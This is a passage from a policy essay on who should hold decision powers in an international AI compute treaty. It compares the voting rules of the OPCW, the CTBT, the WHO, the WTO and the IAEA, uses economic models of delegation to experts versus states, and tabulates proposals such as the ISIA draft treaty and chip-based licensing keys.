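The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. It would ban all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) gives a council of 51 states 96 hours to decide on an inspection, which goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. Diplomats call this a green-light rule and the chemical weapons rule a red-light rule.

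A test-ban inspection needs 30 votes to start, but once it has begun, it continues unless the council votes to stop it. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days, and 26 members must then vote within 72 hours to end the inspection. It could therefore continue with only ten supporters if fewer than 26 of the other 41 members voted against it. Drilling for samples and extending the inspection beyond the normal 60 days each need 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors themselves recommend ending early, the inspection ends unless 34 members reject the recommendation.

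Governments probably chose this sequence because they wanted to control the first intrusion but did not want a suspected state's allies to halt an inspection halfway. An AI treaty could copy the sequence for suspicious data centres, but it would need a faster timetable. An underground explosion can leave radioactive traces for weeks, while the operators of a data centre could erase much of the evidence of a training run well within 96 hours.

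### The same governments under six rules

Suppose a government asks an AI agency to inspect a large data centre that it says a neighbouring country is hiding. A board of 35 states, which includes neither country, has to deal with the request. The table applies six rules to two ways the board might split, with the thresholds scaled to 35 seats. In the first, the governments split as the IAEA's governors did in November 2025, with 19 in favour, 3 against and 13 abstaining or absent. In the second, 9 favour the inspection and 26 oppose it.

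| Rule | What decides the matter | 19 for, 3 against | 9 for, 26 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (chemical weapons) | 27 votes against stop it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Negative consensus (WTO reports) | Only unanimous rejection stops it | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Simple majority of votes cast (IAEA) | More votes for than against | Goes ahead | No inspection |
| Test-ban inspection | 21 votes in favour start it | No inspection | No inspection |
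| Two-thirds of all members (OPCW Council, ordinary decisions) | 24 votes in favour start it | No inspection | No inspection |
| Ordinary consensus | One objection stops it | No inspection | No inspection |

In the first case, only three governments oppose the inspection, yet three of the six rules prevent it. Under the test-ban rule, it fails by two votes because 13 governments express no view. In the second case, the inspection goes ahead under the challenge rule although 26 of the 35 governments oppose it, because 26 is just short of the three quarters needed to stop it.

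That second result is less undemocratic than it might seem, because a small minority can use a challenge inspection only to establish facts, not to punish anyone. The accused state may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Afterwards the Council reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether the state broke the Convention. It also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

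A compute key works like a green-light rule because approval requires a signature. If designers wanted the board's silence to count as approval, they would have to tell someone to sign whenever the board did not object in time. The chip could not check whether the board had objected.

### When one official decides

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), rather than its member states, decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but neither can overrule him. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached agreement.

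Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci's *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* recounts that the World Health Assembly, where all member states sit, agreed on a package of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Under them, the Director-General must now also determine whether an emergency is a "pandemic emergency", a graver category for communicable diseases that are spreading widely or are likely to. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) treats this as an expansion of his powers.

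The amendments themselves took effect by default. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* explains that changes to the regulations automatically bind each state after a notice period unless that state tells the Director-General that it rejects them. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that accept it or, like the IAEA's 1999 amendment, cannot take effect until enough states accept it. The health amendments came into force in September 2025, about 15 months after the vote. The United States rejected them, so they do not bind it.

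Governments can tolerate giving one official so much discretion because his declaration obliges them to do very little. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses that his emergency recommendations are still not binding. A Director General with a compute key could be just as independent of the board, but his decisions would directly control the chips.

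Leaving the decision to one person doesn't prevent inaction either. In January 2020 the WHO's committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General waited another week before declaring an emergency. States that wanted an earlier declaration had no vote to force one.

### How one member stopped the WTO's appeals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes closer to giving experts a binding decision. When one member complains about another's trade policy, a panel of usually three people judges the case. They serve as individuals, and governments may not instruct them. Under the WTO's dispute rules (reproduced in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database), the members adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members decide by consensus to reject it. METI, Japan's trade ministry, calls this "negative consensus". The winning government is also a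 member, so it can block a rejection by objecting.

Under the WTO's predecessor, a ruling was adopted only if no government objected, so the losing government could block it. The WTO ended that veto with negative consensus, under which a ruling is adopted unless every member agrees to reject it. The same rule applies to rulings on appeal and to requests for permission to retaliate against a member that ignores a ruling.

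But the drafters kept ordinary consensus for appointing the appeal judges. The Appellate Body has seven seats with four-year terms, and three of its members must hear each case. The United States refused to agree to new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge was left. A panel takes around eleven months on average, according to the WTO Chairs Programme's *WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (2024). Members may not adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing government could now stall the result by filing an appeal that nobody was able to hear.

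The American complaint had some basis in the rules. In 2020 the US trade representative's office (USTR) accused the Appellate Body of repeatedly disregarding its 90-day deadline, which under the rules it may "in no case" exceed. But the remedy was out of proportion to missed deadlines. The other members had no practical way to respond, because the rules require them to fill vacancies as they arise but provide no fallback if they cannot agree on an appointment.

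If an AI treaty gave the key to a Director General whom states appointed by consensus, one government could block a successor and leave the chips without a signer when his term ended. The simplest protections are to keep the incumbent in office until the members choose a successor, or to let a majority choose one after a fixed period. The majority vote is better, because keeping the incumbent gives his supporters a reason to stall.

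A default can also fail because governments refuse to recognise it. The "snapback" clause in the 2015 Iran deal was meant to get around the veto in the Security Council. Once a party complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would help to restore sanctions instead of preventing them. When the sanctions returned in 2025, Russia and China refused to accept the result.

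### An inspection nobody has requested

The challenge inspection has the strongest default of any inspection rule here, but no government is publicly known to have used it since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security treaties for designers of AI agreements, says that the OPCW investigates alleged violations through fact-finding missions and challenge inspections. This is misleading, because only the fact-finding missions are known to have been used.

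The rule makes it hard for the Council to stop an inspection, but a government still has to ask for one. To do so, it must publicly accuse another state and hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Governments also have gentler options, such as asking the other state for an explanation, which that state must give within ten days.

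Even without any requests, the rule may have deterred some governments from cheating, because any rival could send inspectors at short notice. Deterrence of that kind leaves no record. But after nearly thirty years without a request, a government has little reason to fear one.

The OPCW's staff cannot demand a challenge inspection. An AI treaty could give its inspectors that right and give the board a short time to object. Staff don't have to worry about retaliation against their country, so they would probably use the power more often than states would. But if inspectors chose the targets, they would face the same complaints about selective suspicion that the IAEA's staff have faced.

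### Naming the attackers in Syria

The war in Syria showed what states can do when the responsible body is deadlocked. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons there. The team blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two others. The team's mandate ended in November 2017 after a series of Russian vetoes, according to a British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). The OPCW's fact-finding mission continued, but UN News (2018) noted that it could report only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them.

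Britain and its allies took the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, where every OPCW member has a vote and none has a veto. Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, reports that more than 64 countries backed the request for a special session. The session rejected five proposed amendments and adopted the British draft on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, lists the votes by country. Those voting against included Russia, China, Iran, Syria, India, South Africa and the Philippines.

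The outcome here also depended on the voting rule. The sponsors needed support from two-thirds of the members voting yes or no, and they got 82 votes, or 77%. Those 82 were only 42% of the OPCW's 193 members. If the Convention had required two-thirds of all members, the sponsors would have needed 129 votes.

The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, gave the secretariat two new tasks. In Syria, the staff were to identify the perpetrators wherever the fact-finding mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons, unless the earlier UN and OPCW team had already reported on the case. They could investigate each case without a further vote. Elsewhere, the Director-General could help to identify attackers only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asked him to.

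The opponents then tried to stop the work through the budget. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the 2019 budget, which included money for the new investigators. The budget failed with 27 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, one vote short of the required two-thirds of all 41 members. In November it went to the full Conference, where abstentions don't count, and passed by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. Russia and China also proposed that a working group under the Council review how to carry out the June decision, but their proposal was defeated by 82 votes to 30.

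When the board did not act, the full membership could do so instead. The IAEA does not allow this for non-compliance. An AI treaty could send a question automatically to all members if the board had not settled it within a set time. That might be too slow for decisions about a single training run, but it would suit budgets, rulesets and appointments.

### Did the staff exceed the treaty?

Russia rejected the June decision on the day of the vote. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, argued for the Russian delegation that the Conference, the Council and the secretariat all lacked a mandate to say who had violated the Convention, and that the members could create one only by amending the treaty. He added that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution, or deciding who is responsible, is among the most important parts of that power.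 Iran argued similarly that the Convention gave the staff no right to attribute attacks.

The Convention doesn't expressly give staff the job of naming attackers, but it bans states from using chemical weapons and requires the Council to consider cases of non-compliance. The Council can hardly decide whether a state has broken that ban without asking who used the weapons. The secretariat must also report doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve. Identifying an attacker is not coercion, since somebody else still has to decide on a penalty.

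Both routes Russia preferred would have let it block the decision alone. It has a veto in the Security Council, where it had just ended the joint team's mandate. An amendment conference under the Convention cannot adopt a proposal if any state votes against it. So the dispute was partly about what should happen by default when members disagree over a new power.

The objection still has some force, because a state joins a treaty on known terms and a high bar for amendments protects it from a majority that wants to change them later. That worry may explain some of the votes from India and South Africa, which had less reason than Russia to protect Syria's government. But the objection is to what the other states did, not the staff, who did what the Conference had told them to do. If negotiators want an AI body's staff to name the company or government behind a forbidden training run, they should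 write that into the treaty at the start.

Russia has since lost the ability to block decisions from inside the Council. It missed re-election by one vote in 2023 and failed again in November 2026, when it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. IAEA members could not remove Russia from their board this way, because Russia's designated seat never comes up for election.

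### What governments did with the names

The new investigation team began work in June 2019. Its fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, was published in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack (OPCW, 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitor, counts six attacks that the team's reports attribute to Assad's forces. One of these is the attack at Douma, and two former inspectors dispute the investigation of it. In its fourth report, the team blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, which makes it harder to claim that the team looked only for evidence against the government. Syria and Russia called the team illegal and did not cooperate with its Douma inquiry, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

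The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court requires. The team publishes its conclusions but cannot impose penalties.

The states acted on the first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted to condemn Syria, as HSToday reported, and set out what it had to declare and put right. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member had received such a penalty before.

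The penalty came about a year after the report, which was quick compared with the IAEA's cases. But it was small. Assad's government lost its vote in The Hague but kept its hidden weapons, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions over the attacks. The staff could now tell governments authoritatively who was responsible, but this did not make governments any more willing to accept the downsides of responding.

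The suspension continued by default, year after year, without another vote. Under the 2021 decision, it was to end once the Director-General confirmed that Syria had completed the measures required in July 2020. In July 2026, after Assad's fall, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights anyway. DW reports that 67 states sponsored the decision and that the Council adopted it by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances". According to SNHR, 19 of the 26 issues that the secretariat had raised were still unresolved at the end of June.

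States had thus given the staff a technical test and then bypassed it. They had good reasons. The new government had opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who had found dozens of leftover chemical bombs and rockets, and AP (2026) reports that the Council also approved plans to destroy some of the stockpile. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more, so a new government could cooperate fully and still need years to finish. But the members also gave up some of their leverage over the remaining 19 issues. If a chip restored a country's licences only after the Director General signed, the states could not make that exception unless they could also direct him to sign or sign themselves.

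### Requests and unpaid bills

The second task from 2018, helping states identify attackers on their own territory, may soon face a larger test. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report concluding that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the Convention forbids. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government said the secretariat had confirmed the report's methodology, and called on the OPCW to independently identify those responsible.

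Outside Syria, the 2018 decision lets the staff start identifying attackers only when the state where the attack happened requests it. Ukraine has good reason to make that request, but a government that may have used chemical weapons against its own people does not. Britain could only call on Sudan, where chemical weapons use has been alleged, to complete a national investigation and share the results. Negotiators writing a similar rule for AI should expect the same gap when a government itself is hiding the data centre.

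Even work that starts automatically needs people to do it. On 23 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior-Matter, told the Conference that about €20 million in contributions for 2026, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she had asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December. If an AI body ran out of money, it might have nobody to renew the chips' licences, and data centres could stop even in the countries that had paid.

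## Which decisions suit expert staff, and which suit accountable states?

Expert staff suit decisions that require rare skill, take a long time to produce results, or could badly hurt a minority. States suit decisions that involve bargaining or a choice between values. Economists who study delegation have reached roughly this answer, but most of their models describe voters and officials inside one country. An international board differs from an elected government in ways that weaken some of the arguments for both expert staff and states.

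### Why governments give power away

Staff usually know more than delegates, and they can apply one standard to every case. Governments also give power to independent officials because they don't trust themselves to keep their promises.

Central banks are the standard example. A government promises low inflation, and employers and workers agree wages on that basis. Once they have signed, the government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than the contracts assumed. Employers and workers expect this and disbelieve the promise, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) recounts Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument that a country does better with an independent central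 banker who especially dislikes inflation.

States that agreed to forbid dangerous training runs would face a similar temptation. A government whose own company had a forbidden run ready would gain by making an exception, and its rivals, expecting this, would be less willing to hold back. Independent staff with a compute key could make the promise more believable. The IAEA board's long delay in reporting Iran was a mild example of the problem.

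Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulators, concluded in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that an agency created to make a promise credible should act as a trustee that can refuse its founders' wishes, rather than as an agent that carries them out. By that standard the IAEA's Director General is an agent, because the Statute puts him under the board's authority.

Credibility cannot fully explain what governments delegate. Alesina and Tabellini point out that taxing and spending are also full of time inconsistency, yet societies almost never give them to independent officials, because politicians want to keep the power to reward their supporters. In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini suggest that politicians hand over risky tasks such as monetary policy partly because a central bank makes a good scapegoat. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*,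 identify conditions under which delegating to an expert gives a politician plausible deniability.

Governments might be happy to let staff approve the most dangerous runs so that they could blame somebody else for a disaster. This casts some doubt on the claim that states should decide because they take responsibility for the consequences.

### The politician and the judge

Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) compares a "politician", who must win re-election, with a "judge", who keeps the job whatever she does. Most of what it says about judges also applies to appointed civil servants with secure posts.

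Maskin and Tirole's model has two rounds, each with a choice between two actions, only one of which is right for the public. The public leans towards the action it thinks is more likely to be right. Suppose that action is right 60% of the time. Officials know which action is right, but 30% of them want the opposite of what an informed public would want, and nobody can tell in advance who they are. The table shows the average number of right decisions out of two, using these illustrative percentages in the model's formulas.

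| Who decides | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, by direct vote | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| A judge | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| A politician who mainly wants to keep the job | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| A politician who cares more about the decision | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| A politician who wants the job and expects her choice to be checked soon | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

A politician who mainly wants to keep her job picks the popular action even when she knows it is wrong, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. In the second round she faces no election and acts like a judge. Her total always falls between the public's and the judge's, so she is never the best choice.

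If an elected official cares more about the decision than the job, she follows her own view from the start. Voters keep her if she chose the popular action, because such officials are a little more likely to share their interests, and replace her if she didn't. Her first decision is no better than a judge's, so the small gain from having elections comes from replacing some bad officials.

Quick feedback changes the result much more. Even a politician with the wrong aims will choose correctly in order to be re-elected, if voters are likely enough to find out before the election whether she did. The more she values office, the less likely this has to be. If a second term is worth twice as much to her as getting her way in the first, voters must find out more than half the time.

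A judge also has more reason than a politician to study a question. She investigates if the chance that the popular answer is wrong, multiplied by what she gains from getting it right, outweighs the effort. Research is less useful to a politician because she may find that the right decision would lose her the election. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed officials, particularly when the public is poorly informed and results come slowly.

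They also warn that majority decisions can harm a minority more than they help everyone else. For example, most governments on a board might mildly prefer to refuse one country's training run. Suppose the refusal does a net good of 1 unit in four such cases out of five, and a net harm of 5 units in the fifth, nearly all of it to that country. If the majority always got its way, the average result would be a net loss of 0.2 units per case. In the model, judges do best when serious harm to a minority is likely enough, and politicians do best when the risk is moderate.

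They conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, because they are more likely to put an important decision ahead of keeping their jobs, and that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones. Both conclusions depend on voters being able to remove an official whose choices look suspicious.

Nobody can vote the designated members off the IAEA's board, and most elected members leave on schedule anyway. To the rest of the membership, both are closer to judges than politicians. The OPCW does better here, since its members voted Russia off the Executive Council. But governments that face elections face them at home, where voters care how a decision affects their own country. Without a way to remove governments from its seats, an AI board could have members who pander to voters at home but are as secure in their positions as judges.

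### Experts who want a good name

Judges in Maskin and Tirole's model answer to nobody. Alesina and Tabellini instead assume that top officials want to look competent, because others in their profession are watching and may offer them jobs. A politician seeking re-election only needs results good enough to pass a threshold, whereas an official always gains from a better result because he wants to seem as able as possible.

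In their model, a result is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and observers see only the result. The policymaker chooses how hard to work before knowing how able he is at this task. The question is who will work harder.

When ability varies widely, a good result is better evidence of talent, so the official works harder to produce one. The politician works less, because her result could fall almost anywhere and a little extra effort is unlikely to carry her over the threshold. When results depend more on luck, both work less, so poor monitoring alone doesn't favour either.

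The next table shows results from their formulas, with the spread due to luck held at 1, the rewards for talent and office both set to 1, and a simple cost of effort. The numbers have no natural unit. Different rewards would move the crossover but would not reverse the direction.

| Spread of ability (variance) | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
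| 4 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

People vary widely in their ability to work out whether a company has hidden part of a training run, and most could not do it at all. This is the strongest theoretical argument for giving such work to professionals.

However, the argument assumes that the people who judge an official's talent want what the public wants. The employers most eager to hire a good AI evaluator are the companies whose models she evaluates. The argument still holds if they see toughness as a sign of skill, but if they prefer evaluators who cause no trouble, her ambition gives her a reason to be lenient. An AI body could reduce this problem with high pay and a long ban on joining a company she has judged, though both would make recruitment expensive.

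Alesina and Tabellini also consider a policymaker dividing a cake among three voters. A politician needs only two of them, so she gives each of those two half and the third nothing. She can also work less, because a smaller cake still satisfies her two supporters. An official told to divide the cake equally treats everyone better, if they can trust him to follow the instruction. They cite India, where an independent Finance Commission shares tax revenue among the states and a Planning Commission that included ministers also made transfers. Stuti Khemani found that the Finance Commission's transfers fitted the stated aims of fairness better.

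But somebody must first decide what division is fair. India's commission could use criteria that governments had already accepted, such as poverty. Governments have no comparable agreement on how much frontier computing each country deserves. In the model, politicians refuse to delegate such choices even when their voters would benefit, so governments negotiating an AI treaty would probably keep these choices for themselves too.

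### Who really decides?

A treaty can give a decision to the board without giving the governors real control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little to overrule a subordinate approves whatever the subordinate suggests, and so has only formal authority.

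Suppose the governors have formal authority over every file but study only 10% of them well enough to judge for themselves, while the staff know the right course in 80%. If these chances are independent, the governors have real authority over 10% of the files. In another 72%, only the staff know the right course, so the board adopts their recommendation. In the remaining 18%, neither group knows enough to recommend anything.

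Heavy workloads and urgent deadlines give the staff more real authority. A large board can have the same effect, because a government that gets only a small share of the benefit from checking a file has less reason to check it. Governments that disagree have more reason to check files themselves. The United States and China would probably read each other's files carefully, while the smaller members relied on the staff or on whichever large power they trusted.

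More scrutiny can be counterproductive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates who expect to be overruled put less work into finding good options. When their aims differ greatly from their superior's, they also withhold information that would make it easier to overrule them. A board might therefore learn more about a doubtful safety test from staff who had the final say than from staff who only advised. The treaty could make reporting compulsory, but that rule would be hard to enforce when an evaluator has only a suspicion.

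Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between full control and none, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can act without prior approval, and the superior can stop him later. Stopping him has drawbacks for the superior, so she steps in only when the stakes are high, and he keeps most of his initiative. This works only if she can still undo the action when she learns of it.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explain in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international staff gain a subtler kind of power by deciding which category a case belongs to, which influences the response. The IAEA made such a decision in 2003 when it chose between "breach" and "non-compliance". Staff at an AI body would have to decide whether ten linked training jobs were ten small runs or one large run, and governments might not notice that the staff had made a choice.

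Barnett and Finnemore also show how staff go wrong without being captured. Staff come to treat procedures as ends in themselves, and their habits can keep them from recognizing an unusual case. Barnett and Finnemore trace part of the UN's failure in Rwanda in 1994 to a peacekeeping culture in which officials had learned to value neutrality and the consent of the parties. An AI body could fail in the same way if it kept approving every model that passed a familiar set of tests after dangers had emerged that those tests didn't cover. Because staff apply rules consistently, which is one of their main advantages, they would then make the same mistake in every country at once.

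### Accountable to whom?

Even if experts can fail like this, a board's accountability is not enough reason to prefer it, because the board may be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, divide accountability into three parts: standards the decision-maker must meet, information about whether it met them, and somebody's ability to penalize it for failing. They argue that most global institutions are already accountable in this sense, but often to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long answered to its largest donors, which does little for the people its projects affect.

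A governor on a board of states answers to a ministry, which can recall him for disobeying. Whether that ministry answers to anyone else depends on the country, so the term "accountable states" fits some members poorly. China's government does not face competitive elections. Niger's army seized power in 2023, and Niger's governor still had one vote in the board's decisions on Iran.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as a sufficient basis for legitimacy, by which they mean the right to rule. A government that violates its own people's rights lacks legitimacy, so its consent cannot confer any. They argue that weak states, even democratic ones, may consent to the World Trade Organization only because staying out would be ruinous. Similarly, a state with no chip industry might join an AI agreement because it could not otherwise buy chips. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners,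 and people in a hundred countries might use or suffer from a model that three governments had approved.

Their own standard requires less than full democracy. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, should bring benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and should broadly follow its own procedures and aims. The continuing consent of democracies that respect rights is a strong presumptive requirement, but it isn't enough. The institution must also give outsiders the information to challenge its decisions and even whom it answers to.

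None of this clearly favours a board over staff. A secretariat could meet most of these conditions by publishing its reasons and correcting its mistakes, while a board that voted in public but gave no reasons could fail several. The IAEA treated Romania and South Korea differently without explaining why, and such inconsistency counts against an institution under these conditions. Staff controlling AI compute keys would also have trouble meeting them, because companies' secrets would limit what they could publish.

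The better argument for giving decisions to states is that they can withdraw from the agreement and can bargain with one another. If the United States or China left, the agreement would govern very little of the world's computing, so their continuing consent matters whether or not it confers legitimacy. Staff can suggest a bargain but have nothing of their own to offer, whereas a government might give up a training run if a rival did the same, or if it could share the results of a safer project. The abstract of the 2004 draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* says that politicians do better when flexibility is valuable, or when a decision requires linking several policies and compensating the losers.

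### The atomic plants of 1946

In 1946 the US government seriously considered giving an international staff much more power than holding a key would give them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written for the State Department that March, proposed an authority that would control uranium supplies, run the dangerous plants itself, and license countries to do safer work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that several plans of the period would have given an international organization a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

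The report's proposals were meant to give the authority the information it would need to exercise real power, an idea that anticipated Aghion and Tirole. According to the report, inspectors visiting national plants would always know less than the engineers who ran them, and able scientists would not want a career as policemen. Staff who ran the plants and did their own research would understand the technology and could recognise a new danger.

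Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet government rejected it. In March 1947 its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council that his country could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would govern the authority. At the time, the United States and its friends held most of the votes in UN bodies.

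The objection extended beyond the staff to the states that would instruct them. Engineers might promise to serve no government, but most people qualified to run the plants came from the American, British and Canadian projects, and a majority of states would appoint the engineers' chief. Putting experts in charge of the plants still left open who would control the experts. China could make a similar objection to an AI authority full of American engineers, and so could the United States if a hostile majority chose the Director General.

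The events of 1946 are far from a clean test of delegation to staff, because Stalin was already building a bomb and the American plan let the United States keep its own weapons while the system came into force. Hatz reviews research that also attributes the failure to growing Cold War tension, secrecy and domestic politics. She reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The Soviet government might have refused any design in 1946, but its stated objection was reasonable, and promising that the staff would be independent did not address it.

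### Sorting four compute decisions

The criteria point clearly to one holder for two of the four decisions and split the other two.

| Decision | For staff | For states | Better holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a run | Rare skill; the same method for everyone | Little | Staff |
| Setting a threshold | Technical evidence | Divides gains and losses among countries | States |
| Authorizing a run | Slow feedback; risk to a minority | Bargaining; a mistake is hard to undo | Staff where the rules settle the case, states where they do not |
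| Halting a run | Urgency; a pause is reversible | A lasting ban may cause a crisis | Staff for a short pause, states for a ban |

Measuring a run, which means establishing how much computing it used and what it was for, suits expert staff. A vote by governments cannot make the measurement more accurate, and governments whose companies are involved have reasons to prefer a different result. The staff should publish their method, because decisions about what to count can matter as much as the counting. A second team can repeat the measurement, which gives the staff the quick feedback that expert work often lacks.

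Choosing the threshold above which training runs need approval is not a purely technical decision. A high threshold affects only a few leading companies, while a low one also restricts universities and countries trying to catch up. Staff can estimate how the danger grows with the size of a run, but states have to decide how much danger to accept and who should bear the burden of avoiding it. British ministers similarly choose the inflation target and leave the Bank of England to set interest rates. The AI arrangement would be harder to assess, because inflation figures are published every month and there is no equivalent measure of catastrophes avoided.

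States would also be tempted to raise the threshold just as their own companies reached it. They could reduce this temptation by revising the threshold only at fixed dates, after the staff had published their evidence. Aghion and Tirole's argument applies here too, because staff who offered the states only two options would already have made much of the decision.

Authorizing a run is harder to assign. Where the treaty specifies which tests a model must pass, staff should decide, because the work resembles a judge's. Staff are more likely than a board to study the file, and a company has more to fear from a hostile majority of governments than from an official applying a rule. If there were hundreds of applications a year, a board would approve most of them without reading them.

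But staff would probably refuse too many runs. Everyone would know who had approved a run that caused a disaster, while nobody would see what was lost when staff refused a run that would have been safe and useful. Drug regulators face the same imbalance. It gives officials who care about their reputations a reason to be cautious, which Alesina and Tabellini's model leaves out because it assumes observers always see the result. Governments would instead be too quick to approve their own companies' runs and to refuse their rivals'.

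States have the better claim to decide when the rules do not cover a case, for example when a model passes every required test but shows an ability that the tests were not designed to detect. Somebody then has to weigh a large possible benefit against a danger that nobody can measure, and governments may want to attach conditions or share the results. Contingent delegation, in which staff decide and the board can overrule them later, is little help here because the board cannot recall copies of the model after the run has finished.

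Contingent delegation suits decisions to halt a training run much better. A dangerous run may finish before 35 delegates can get instructions from their capitals. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the company can usually resume a halted run from the last copy, though it loses time and pays for idle chips. Staff could stop a run for a few days on strong evidence, and the board could end the halt early if it disagreed.

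A lasting halt is different because one country may lose a project worth billions, and if the project has military uses, its government may treat the halt as a hostile act. Staff cannot offer that government anything in return or promise that its rivals will stop too. States can, but Maskin and Tirole's warning about minorities applies most to this decision, because a majority may be willing to stop a run that only one state wanted.

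## What do AI proposals give to staff, and what to states?

Most proposals for an international AI body describe what it would do but leave open who inside it would decide. The main exception is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The ISIA's Director-General could change some rules alone, but a council of states would have to agree to the changes after 30 days. The website If Anyone Builds It published the draft to accompany a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and offer the text as an illustration.

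Three other designs are detailed enough to compare with it. Aarne and Petrie propose that major states sign the rules stored on chips. The 2024 start switch would require every key holder to sign before a large run could begin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor developers and spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

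| Power | ISIA draft | Aarne and Petrie's rulesets | Belfield's agency | Start switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets thresholds | The treaty; the Director-General for 30 days; then the council | All approver states together | Governments, using shared standards | Not stated |
| Inspects | Staff, after the council approves a challenge inspection | Staff of an international body, the states' own people, or both | Agency auditors | Not stated |
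| Authorizes a run | "The ISIA"; organ not stated | The stored rules, automatically | National regulators | All key holders together |
| Halts a run | The government on whose territory it takes place | The stored rules; with licences, major states acting together | National regulators | Any key holder, before the start |
| Can overrule | The council, after 30 days | Nobody can overrule a veto; a majority can extend old rules | Not stated | Nobody |
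| Appoints the head | The council, by two-thirds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the four explicitly gives a compute key to an international secretariat. The start switch comes closest, because an international body is among the possible holders, but nobody has said whether its staff or its member states would sign. Belfield mentions operating licences signed by "a counterparty", but doesn't say who that is.

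### Thirty days for the Director-General

The ISIA treaty would require governments to forbid training above certain limits and to accept monitoring of any linked group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which several governments had begun to require extra scrutiny when Belfield wrote. A single unmonitored group of chips would therefore be too slow for a frontier training run.

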